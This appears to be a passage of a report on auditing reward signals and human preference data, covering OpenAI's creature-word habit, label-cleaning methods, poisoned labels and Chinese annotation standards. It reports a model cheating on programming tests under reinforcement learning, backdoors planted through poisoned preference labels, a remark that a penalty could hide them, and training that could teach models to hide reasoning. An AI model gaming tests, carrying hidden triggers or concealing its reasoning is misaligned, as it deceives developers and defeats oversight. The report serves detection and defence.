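The habit spread less when the training prompt put the model in a state further from its default. After training with a prompt named Playful Mentor, which sounds similar to OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under others. The gap nearly disappeared if the model had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, falling from 63.5 points to 4.8 when averaged over three later training prompts. Without that earlier training, a Nerdy reward might be expected to stay mostly within the Nerdy personality.

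If the same holds for OpenAI's much larger models, creature words in the general fine-tuning data would have taught the habit directly and also made later Nerdy training spread further. That remains a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues taught their models the word by imitation and not through a reward. In their separate reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming tests. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A version of the extra penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the improvement in accuracy.

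A developer could use such a penalty when a reward is supposed to affect only one personality. It would be less suitable for training meant to improve the model's default behaviour, because it discourages changes to that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also found that the penalty made deliberately trained backdoors more specific to their cue, so someone planting a backdoor could use it to make the bad behaviour harder to notice.

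#### GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This shows that removing a personality from the product does not remove what a model has learned. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 also trained on the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself.

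When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The public found the instruction before OpenAI published its explanation. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post from the previous day in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, guessed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Adding the instruction took much less work than retraining, but it didn't remove the model's underlying tendency. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to restore the goblin mentions.

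### Where the Nerdy reward came from

OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from people's preferences or from criteria its developers wrote. If annotators compared playful answers, some of them may have found creature metaphors charming, and a reward model could have extended their taste to every subject. OpenAI could then look for the source of this bias in the labels and the annotators' instructions. If developers instead wrote a description of a nerdy style and had a language model grade answers against it, there would be no labels to correct, and they would have to change the description or the grader.

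OpenAI acknowledged that it "unknowingly" gave high rewards to creature metaphors, which is good evidence that a reward can contain a preference nobody intended. Those rewards may not have come from human feedback. Comparing answers works whether they did or not, because the auditor needs only the answers and their scores.

### Testing a reward before use

A developer could run OpenAI's comparison before training, without a particular word in mind. A program would calculate the uplift of every common word under every reward signal and list the largest uplifts. With 20,000 words and 30 signals, there would be 600,000 comparisons, and about 6,000 would pass a 1% significance test by chance. Staff could look first at words with a large uplift across many unrelated tasks, then repeat the scoring with each word replaced.

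The test also has to cover the conditions in which the reward will apply. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists biases for auditing games, in which auditors look for a planted fault. One of the reward-model biases gives Spanish answers a higher score if they contain a colour word, and another favours German answers that ask the user for a tip. A check in English would find neither. Similarly, a check that left out the Nerdy prompt could have missed OpenAI's problem.

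A reward can accidentally favour more than single words. OpenAI has also developed Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which trains a model to write a readable list of criteria. A second model judges pairs of answers by those criteria, and training favours lists that make the second model's preferences match the reward model's. Staff can then check the list for anything they didn't intend. Because ARGO aims for overall agreement, it is better suited to finding common preferences than rare ones. If only one pair in 1,000 involves a goblin, leaving goblins off the list barely reduces agreement.

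Another approach is to build the reward from readable criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests a reward in which listed good behaviours can only raise the score and listed bad ones can only lower it, even when the preference data are biased. This would prevent biased labels from making the reward favour a listed bad behaviour, but a coding error could still reverse the total later, and a criterion such as "playful" could still reward goblins if the grader considers them playful.

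Tests before launch will miss some preferences. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown faults from users' responses. The November complaints about overfamiliarity were a signal of this kind. If OpenAI had also broken down the creature mentions by personality then, it might have found the connection to the Nerdy personality about four months sooner and possibly kept the habit out of GPT-5.5.

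### Reviewing changes to a reward

A second person should approve each new version of a reward signal, as with a new dataset version. The developer should also record who wrote it, its weight, the prompts it applies to and the training runs that used it. An investigator who sees a new habit in GPT-5.1 can then list the signals that changed since the previous model and test those first. The records would also help with changes in weight, such as the weakened primary reward in GPT-4o.

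A reviewer can easily miss a misplaced minus sign in a large reorganisation of code, so human approval needs to be backed by an automatic test. The team could keep a few pairs of answers in which one is clearly better and run them through the full training code after every change. In 2019, a cheerful sentence paired with an explicit one would have exposed the bug within seconds. The test must check the final reward, because the reward model's own scores were correct. For the same reason, a monitor should record those scores separately during training. In the faulty run, they would have fallen while the final reward appeared to improve, and a program could have stopped the run while everyone slept.

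OpenAI has made at least one other mistake that such checks could address. It tries not to reward models based on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a model trained to make its reasoning look good may hide what it is doing. But OpenAI accidentally did so in training runs for several released models, which shows that a written policy is weak protection if the training code doesn't enforce it. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised, and hoped that a new system would prevent a repeat.

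### Records for answers that models wrote

The provenance records described for human labels should also cover training examples written by models. Each record needs to include the model's version, the system prompt, and the reward signals that helped select the answer. With these records, OpenAI could have removed every answer that a model wrote under the Nerdy prompt, including those with tics that nobody had yet identified.

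Filtering by word is simpler but less precise. It removes legitimate answers about frogs along with the unwanted metaphors, and it misses pigeon metaphors until someone adds "pigeon" to the list. Filtering by prompt alone would not have been enough, because goblins had also become more common in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. The strictest option is to discard all answers from every affected model, but the habit ran from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, so this could remove a large part of the available data over a minor fault. A reasonable compromise is to drop the Nerdy answers, filter the rest by word, and reserve the strictest option for dangerous habits. OpenAI also warns against reusing model answers in preference data, where a model's habits can bias even honest annotators.

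### Letting annotators stop a run

A cord that any annotator can pull will sometimes stop a healthy run. If each of 1,000 annotators has a 0.1% chance of pulling it by mistake on a given day, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that day. With 40 annotators, the chance is about 4%. Requiring two people to pull on the same day lowers the chance for 1,000 annotators to 26%. The developer can also make false alarms less disruptive by pausing the run and saving the model, so that training resumes where it stopped once an engineer has looked at the outputs. This also limits the harm a malicious annotator could do.

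Annotators can report a problem only if they see what the model is writing. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the answers, so annotators weren't reading them as the model trained. A developer using this setup would have to send annotators a sample of answers at regular intervals. If the developer trains in batches, the break between batches is a natural time to do this. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) recommends alternating between collecting labels and training on them, because labels that had to come back within about 30 minutes were hard to check, and the team often discovered that label quality had dropped only after a run had ended.

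An annotator would be unlikely to stop a training run over a single mention of a goblin, which OpenAI calls harmless and even charming. For faults like this, a button that marks an answer as odd would be more useful than a cord that stops the run, provided someone counts the marks between batches and checks which words keep coming up.

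## Audits of finished preference datasets

OpenAI's creature-word audit examined a reward signal, but an auditor can also examine the human labels behind a reward after the annotators have finished. By then the auditor can no longer add gold questions or time the annotators' work, and the dataset may contain only prompts, answers and labels. Outside researchers have mostly studied public datasets, especially HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that it had been cited over 1,000 times and used to train more than 200 models.

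### Relabelling a random sample

The simplest audit is to have other people re-judge a random sample. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Their reviewers found 69 labels correct and 13 wrong, and called the other 18 pairs ties. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 21%, still far below the 39% of labels that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* classed as noisy. If ties also count as noise, the sample gives 31%, which is compatible with 39%. Much of the apparent noise may come from pairs in which neither answer is clearly better.

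Reviewers make mistakes too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers who judged the same summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore do better by having reviewers discuss 100 items than judge 300 alone.

Chehbouni and colleagues relabelled a sample of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, judging whether each preferred answer was good in itself rather than better than the alternative. They read 400 conversations to work out categories, then sorted about 4,200 more by hand, a tenth of the total. In 11.8% of these, the model had refused a harmful request or explained what was wrong with it. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense.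 In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was harmful, and annotators had chosen it because the alternative was worse.

With a sample of this size, chance could shift these figures by only about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers' own view of what counts as harmful affects the figures more, because they did the sorting themselves. Few of the labels are annotator errors, since an annotator who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers has followed the instructions.

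The damage depends on how a developer uses such labels. A reward model learns only that one answer is better than the other, which is true. But developers often fine-tune a model to imitate the preferred answers before DPO, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments. That stage treats every preferred answer as a good example, including the unacceptable 43.7%. A "both unacceptable" button would have let annotators keep these pairs out of the fine-tuning data.

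### How large the sample has to be

If a share $r$ of the labels is bad, a random sample of $n$ items contains at least one bad label with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

| Share of bad labels | 300 items | 600 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99.8% | Practically certain |
| 0.5% | 78% | 95% | Practically certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 45% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad label, an auditor needs a random sample of about $3/r$ items, where $r$ is the fraction of labels that are bad. The reviewer must also recognise the bad label. If reviewers spot only 30% of bad labels, the sample needed at a 0.1% rate grows from about 3,000 items to about 10,000.

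An attack is even harder to recognise when the dataset contains many ordinary errors. Rando and Tramèr's simulated attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data. A sample of 600 items from such a dataset would contain about three poisoned labels and, at the 13% error rate above, about 78 honest mistakes. A reviewer could correct all 81 without suspecting an attack, and the other 98.6% of the dataset would remain unchanged.

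Random sampling therefore works well for measuring common faults but poorly for finding rare ones. The auditor can improve the odds by narrowing the search. If all the bad labels lie in one tenth of the dataset, and the auditor can tell which tenth, a random sample of 300 items from it will contain as many bad labels on average as 3,000 from the whole. Provenance records can narrow the search to certain accounts or dates. Without them, the auditor has to use the content of the items to decide where to look.

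### Reward models that disagree with the label

A program can score both answers in every pair with a reward model and flag the pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Since any reward model makes mistakes, the auditor can use a committee of them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested a committee of six public reward models with two rules for flagging labels. One rule flags a label when a majority of the models disagree with it, and the other flags it only when all six do.

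A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose that 13% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and that each of six reward models independently disagrees with 75% of the wrong labels and 25% of the correct ones. Flagging labels that at least four models disagree with would catch about 1,080 of the 1,300 wrong labels, but would also flag about 327 correct ones. Requiring all six to disagree would flag only about 231 wrong labels and two correct ones. Real reward models often learn from overlapping data and make the same mistakes, so even unanimous disagreement with a label is less reliable than in this example.

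The auditor must then decide whether to delete the flagged labels or flip them. In the example, deleting every label the majority flagged leaves 220 wrong labels among 8,593, or 2.6%. Flipping them corrects the 1,080 wrong labels but also reverses the 327 correct ones, which leaves 5.5% of all labels wrong.

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version, then had a separate reward model score the trained model's answers. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

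| Treatment of the labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if a majority disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if a majority disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Deleting by majority vote scored highest of all 13 methods on every dataset. However, nobody knew which labels were wrong, and the scores came from a reward model, so the committee may partly have removed labels that conflict with reward models' scores in general. When GPT-4o compared answers instead, the model trained on HH-RLHF after majority deletion matched or beat the one trained on the uncleaned data 70.5% of the time. A filter that ignored the labels and kept only the most complex prompts reached 76%.

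The PKU-SafeRLHF column is also odd. Deleting the labels that all six models reject halved the score, but deleting every label that a majority rejects, which includes that smaller group, raised it by a third. Some of these differences may come from unstable training runs.

Yeh and Li also tested a method that needs no outside models. The auditor trains eight reward models on the dataset, averages their scores and flags the pairs in which the preferred answer has the smallest lead over the rejected one. On HH-RLHF, deleting those pairs raised the score only to 6.33, the best result from four cut-offs. The eight models were trained on the same bad labels they were used to find.

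*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that filtering out labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better than none, and excluding the annotators who agreed least with their colleagues did not help.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example changes a trained model, without retraining the model. The auditor needs a small validation set, a group of pairs with labels the auditor trusts. For a training example $d$, its influence on the error over that set is

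$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $d$, which describes how that example affects the model's parameters. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the training data as a whole rises when the parameters change, so multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ converts it into a shift in the parameters. Multiplying by $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ then converts that shift into a change in the validation loss. If the influence is positive, giving the example more weight makes the model worse on the trusted pairs.

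The earlier example of 100 labels on one pair, 70 of them for answer A, has a single parameter, the gap between the two rewards. Each label for A has a gradient of −0.3, each label for B has a gradient of 0.7, and $H$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose a trusted expert also prefers A, so the validation gradient is −0.3. The formula then gives each B label an influence of +1 and each A label an influence of about −0.43. The predicted drop in validation loss from deleting one B label is its influence divided by the number of labels, or 0.01. Refitting the model to the remaining 99 labels lowers the loss from 0.357 to 0.347, as predicted.

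A language model has billions of parameters, so nobody can calculate $H^{-1}$ exactly. Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. In one version of the data, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. For each bias, they built a validation set in which the preferred answers were good and free of that bias. They then measured how often a randomly chosen biased label got a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unbiased one, where guessing gives 50%. The method reached 80% for length and 71.1% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for methods that look for statistical outliers.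 At the same rate of false alarms, it caught more biased labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Flipped labels are an artificial test, so the team also applied the method to the original dataset. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence, measured on the length validation set, to be mislabelled, against 13 in the random sample. A reviewer who starts with the flagged pairs finds errors about 3.6 times as fast as one who checks pairs at random. But 38 of the 100 labels were correct, so deleting every flagged pair without review would discard good data.

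The auditor has to know in advance which bias to look for. Fifty trusted pairs were enough to detect the biases, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the score for detecting bias fell to 62%. To detect a backdoor, the trusted pairs would presumably have to contain the attacker's cue, as gold questions would. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also found the approach promising, but tested it on only one small dataset because it requires so much computation. In that test, a simpler measure, gradient similarity, was better at finding helpful examples and possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

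Influence scores might also help to retrain annotators. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert who labelled 8,218 pairs and had different priorities, such as putting too much weight on length. Adjusting the non-expert's priorities according to the scores raised the agreement between the two by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both rated every answer identically for correctness and style and differed only in how they weighted those ratings, an assumption that favours the method.

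### Discovering what a dataset rewards

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences without deciding beforehand what to look for. Their method represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the method drops any description that doesn't fit.

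The final step checks whether a feature predicts the labels. If $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, the probability that the annotator prefers the first one is

$$P = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

The length term excludes features that merely reflect a preference for longer answers. A large positive $\beta_j$ means annotators tend to choose answers with feature $j$. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in how often annotators choose an answer.

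| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
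| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 such features as helpful. The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

Many of the refusals that Arena voters rejected were correct responses to toxic requests, and the answers they preferred were often unsafe. The team flipped the 1,000 labels in which this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and it did no worse on other tests. Flipping the labels also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in the Arena ranking.

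These voters, however, chose the unsafe answers deliberately, and the developer overruled them. That may well be right, but it is a policy decision, so the records should attribute it to the developer and keep the original vote.

A feature can predict annotators' labels without being what they cared about. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the −34%. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalize answers for mentioning sustainability where it is relevant.

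*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) introduced an earlier method, in which a language model compresses a dataset's preferences into a short list of written principles. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, their own method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the Arena ones, which the earlier method missed. But they left out mathematics and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. For the same reason, their method would probably miss a planted falsehood. A cue in 0.5% of the pairs is also unlikely to get its own feature among the 32.

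### Raters, instructions and the answers on offer

Arena votes and HH-RLHF labels favor opposite behavior on refusals, so combining them trains a model on conflicting preferences. Arena and Reddit voters favor jokes, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer answers without them. Arena voters also like an informal tone, the trait PRISM's annotators dislike most. The labels in all these datasets may still be honest, since they come from different people who had different instructions and chose between different answers.

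PRISM and the later Community Alignment, whose annotators come from several countries, show how much the answers offered to annotators affect which preferences a dataset can record. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the subject. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so its pairs differ more in content. For example, one answer may offer practical steps and the other advice about mindset. If both answers in every pair are equally religious or equally secular, annotators cannot express a preference between religious and secular answers. The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method use no labels, so a developer can check for such gaps before paying anyone to annotate.

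Vague instructions can also distort a dataset. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined when collecting HH-RLHF to get more varied conversations. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, some annotators asked about violent crimes, while others tried to provoke the model with questions about farts or alphabet soup. Training gives all these conversations equal weight. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, where people were trying to provoke bad answers, than in the helpfulness part. In the researchers' experiments on three small models, training on HH-RLHF could make a model refuse harmless questions more often for some demographic groups than for others.

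The mix of raters can reverse the apparent preference. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A. A gets 64% of the votes if the first group supplies 80% of the annotators, but only 46% if it supplies 20%. Relabelling by reviewers drawn from the same pool as the annotators would not reveal that the result depends on the mix.

#### Minority judgements treated as noise

Cleaning can make the imbalance worse. Most of Community Alignment's annotators prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Suppose that everyone always chooses their favourite format, and that a developer has three people judge each pair and keeps only the majority verdict. Paragraphs then win with probability

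$$3(0.18)^2(0.82) + (0.18)^3 = 0.086$$

so their share of the labels falls from 18% to 8.6%. With five people it falls to 4.4%. A committee of reward models that has learned the majority's taste might flag nearly all the votes for paragraphs as errors, and deleting them would make the preference for lists look unanimous.

Taste can be distinguished from carelessness if the dataset identifies its annotators. Someone who likes paragraphs will choose them repeatedly, while misclicks fall on both sides. Community Alignment includes annotator identifiers, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate $\beta_j$ for each annotator. The preference for paragraphs varied nearly twice as much between people as the preference for any other feature. With up to 16 conversations from an annotator, they could predict that person's remaining choices slightly better than with one setting for everyone.

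A saboteur can be consistent too, so the auditor still has to look at what the annotator prefers. A preference for responses written in paragraphs is harmless whoever holds it, but a steady preference for bomb-making instructions whenever a prompt contains a particular unusual word needs an explanation. A developer who keeps annotator identifiers can make that judgement before deleting any data.

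### Poisoned labels that look ordinary

The anomaly detectors that Pathmanathan and colleagues adopted from image research did poorly on preference data. The table shows each method's result on HH-RLHF data with 5% of the labels poisoned.

| Method | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral analysis | Examples the model represents unusually | No useful separation |
| Gradient clustering | Examples that pull the model in an unusual direction | Mostly poisoned clusters held only one to five examples |
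| Removing high-loss examples | Labels the model finds surprising | Missed most of the poison |
| Removing low-loss examples | Labels the model fits very easily | Caught about 60% of one type of poison |

The low-loss filter caught labels that the attacker had picked for their influence on training, but missed most of those picked at random. It may have partly worked because a model that has learned a backdoor has low loss on the poisoned labels. In practice, an auditor would not know which type of poison to expect, and removing the examples a model fits best would also discard many clear, correct labels.

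A flipped label and a few extra words in the prompt are hard to spot in a dataset that already contains thousands of honest mistakes and harmful preferred answers. A more direct check would be to search the prompts for words that repeatedly appear with reversed labels. This could detect a fixed cue, but an attacker who varied the wording would be harder to catch.

### When the better answer carries the bias

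Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe a fault that arises even when annotators always choose the better answer. Annotators usually compare answers from the model that the developer is about to train. If the model's better answers also tend to promote a brand, annotators will choose them for their quality, and the labels will favour the brand. The labels record which answer was chosen but not why, so a reward model trained on them may reward brand promotion as well as quality. Despite the name, this can happen without an attacker among the annotators, and even if the model has no information that it is being trained.

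The team deliberately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it gave either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 HH-RLHF prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. A bias towards the word in GPT-4.1 doesn't explain this gap, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when the content was similar. When people labelled the pairs instead, only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 36.05% of pairs and only the rejected one did in 1.31%, so honest human labels still favoured the word by about 28 to 1.

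Training amplified the bias. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to nearly 100% under both DPO and reinforcement learning. It also rose when the team left the model unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best of several answers. For a version of the model that mixed quality and bias on all prompts, the share rose from 45.4% with one answer to 81.6% with four and 97.2% with sixteen. The figure for four is close to the 91% that would have resulted from picking an answer containing "AI" whenever one was available. The same selection process amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a concern with self-preservation.

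#### Which audits would notice

The human survey was in effect a relabelling audit, and it confirmed the labels. A committee of reward models would probably confirm them too. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that gave lower scores to answers containing the word "AI" when the content was similar. All four still picked the answers containing it, because those answers were better. An influence function would need trusted pairs in which the better answer lacks the bias, and an auditor could write those pairs only if they already suspected the bias. Preference discovery seems the most promising method, since "mentions AI" would strongly predict the labels, but nobody has published that test.

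Hahm and colleagues propose their own detector, which generates 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they form two separate groups, with higher rewards in one. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which was the actual trigger. But when the team used the detector to identify prompts containing the trigger, its false positive rate was 56%, which they concede is too high for practical use.

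Remedies also fell short. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them improved much less in quality. With a third, the share reached 100%. Collecting new labels on the trained model's answers and starting again suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again suffered. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained "AI", so the word no longer predicted which one was preferred.

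How often this happens by accident is unknown. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias artificially and call its natural occurrence an open question. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 tripled the bias, from 11% to 33.2%. The bias didn't grow when both kinds of answer were equally good. In another test, the team mixed biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, and the effect appeared once those pairs made up 5% of the total.

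The result with equally good answers suggests that, once an audit has identified a suspicious feature, a developer can write pairs in which both answers have the same quality and only one has the feature, or in which the better answer lacks it. Annotators' choices on those pairs show whether they favour the feature itself or the quality that accompanied it in the old pairs. This costs more than relabelling, because somebody has to write new answers, but more labels on the old pairs would not distinguish the two causes.

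### Rewriting the data before training

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples in a dataset can treat every example as suspect. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, have a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. For each example, a program retrieves similar harmless examples from a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. The rewriting is meant to remove the harmful content, and often the attacker's cue as well.

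The defence was tested against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, prompts with the cue produced harmful behaviour 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with the harmless examples lowered this to 30.7%, and rewriting without them lowered it to 40.2%. The best competing defence, which filters suspicious words while the model is answering, lowered it to 49%. In a timed test, rewriting lengthened the whole process by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while the competing defence made it about seven times as long.

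A backdoor that still works nearly a third of the time is a serious fault, so rewriting can only supplement other controls. The experiments also used examples for a model to imitate, and the method does not transfer easily to preference pairs. In a poisoned pair, the false label marks the harmful answer as better. Rewriting both answers to be harmless would remove the harmful text, but also the difference the label refers to. Rewriting only the prompt might remove the cue, but the false label would remain as an ordinary error.

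Rewriting would also make honest labels less reliable. An annotator who preferred an answer for its dry tone has not judged the rewritten version, and the rewriting model's verbal habits would enter every example. A developer who rewrites preference data should therefore have people judge a sample of the new pairs again and keep the original text, so that a later auditor can tell whether a strange preference came from the annotators or from the rewriting.

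## What laws and security standards require

Whether the checks described so far are mandatory depends on the country and the product. China has rules specifically for annotation. The European Union's AI Act covers labelling for high-risk systems, but only from December 2027. The United States and its allies have published detailed but voluntary guidance.

### China's rules on annotation

Under Article 8 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies that use human annotators to develop generative AI must write clear and workable annotation rules, assess the quality of the labels, spot-check their accuracy and train the annotators. Inspectors can ask a company to explain its annotation rules and the sources of its training data. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and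 in serious cases they can suspend the service. The measures exempt companies and researchers who do not offer their models to the public in mainland China.

Article 8 doesn't specify how many labels to check or what the training should contain. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail. This national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the many organisations that helped draft it. The standard lists data poisoning as a risk. It clearly covers preference pairs, because it defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt. It probably doesn't cover thumbs-up clicks, because it defines annotators as people who take on annotation tasks.

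The standard places most of its requirements on the organisation that runs the annotation, which is often a contracting firm:

| Subject | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Training | Train annotators and test them, then repeat both regularly and after any major change to the rules; suspend or disqualify those who fail |
| Roles | Assign people to label, review, settle disagreements and supervise; never let the same person label and review in one task |
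| Checking | Spot-check every batch of ordinary labels by hand; have a reviewer approve every safety label |
| Access | Control entry to shared workplaces and secure remote workers' devices and connections; withdraw access from anyone who leaves or is disqualified |
| Logs | Record who did what and when, in enough detail to trace how the data were processed |
| Corrections | Record the old and new labels, who gave each one, and when |

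Several of these requirements address faults from the earlier cases. One complaint about Project Lily was that its rules changed too often, and a firm that had to retest its annotators after every major rule change would have a reason to change the rules less often. The standard also says that the people who check a batch by hand should be chosen at random from annotators who did not work on it, which would make it hard for a dishonest team to check its own labels.

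The rules for safety labels are the strictest. In a preference pair about a dangerous subject, the preferred answer must be safe and respond sensibly to the danger in the prompt. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail this check, the firm should discard the whole batch. The harmlessness data in HH-RLHF would fail badly, because Chehbouni and colleagues found many harmful preferred answers in it. The rule would keep such answers out of the data that a model learns to imitate, but it would also discard many comparisons that a reward model could use.

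The standard fits less well where people have different tastes. It calls for accurate and objective labels, and when annotators disagree, one person makes the final decision. This works for the standard's example, in which a user asks about visiting Beijing and the worse answer recommends Nanjing instead. But a final decision on each pair could erase a minority taste, such as a preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. The firm has to keep a record of the decision, but the standard does not expressly require it to pass on the original votes.

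These checks can also enforce political conformity. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the draft annotation standard, notes that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A reviewer could therefore reject an honest and accurate label for political reasons. Another country could copy the separation of roles and the correction records without adopting China's list of forbidden content.

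#### Whether the standard binds

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, so the annotation standard doesn't bind firms by itself, but it may still matter when a company seeks permission to operate. The 2023 measures require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), supports this filing and refers to the annotation standard on labelling. An official reviewing a filing could therefore use the annotation standard as the benchmark, although the companion standard says only that the two "may" be used together.

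CSET, which also translated the companion standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce that standard's stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The doubt applies at least as much to annotation, because an inspector would have to examine logs and work records at a contracting firm.

A company could comply fully with the annotation standard and still repeat the mistake behind the flattering GPT-4o update, because the standard covers labels but has no clause on how developers weight reward signals. It also lets firms annotate with AI tools without expressly requiring them to mark which labels a machine produced.

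### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

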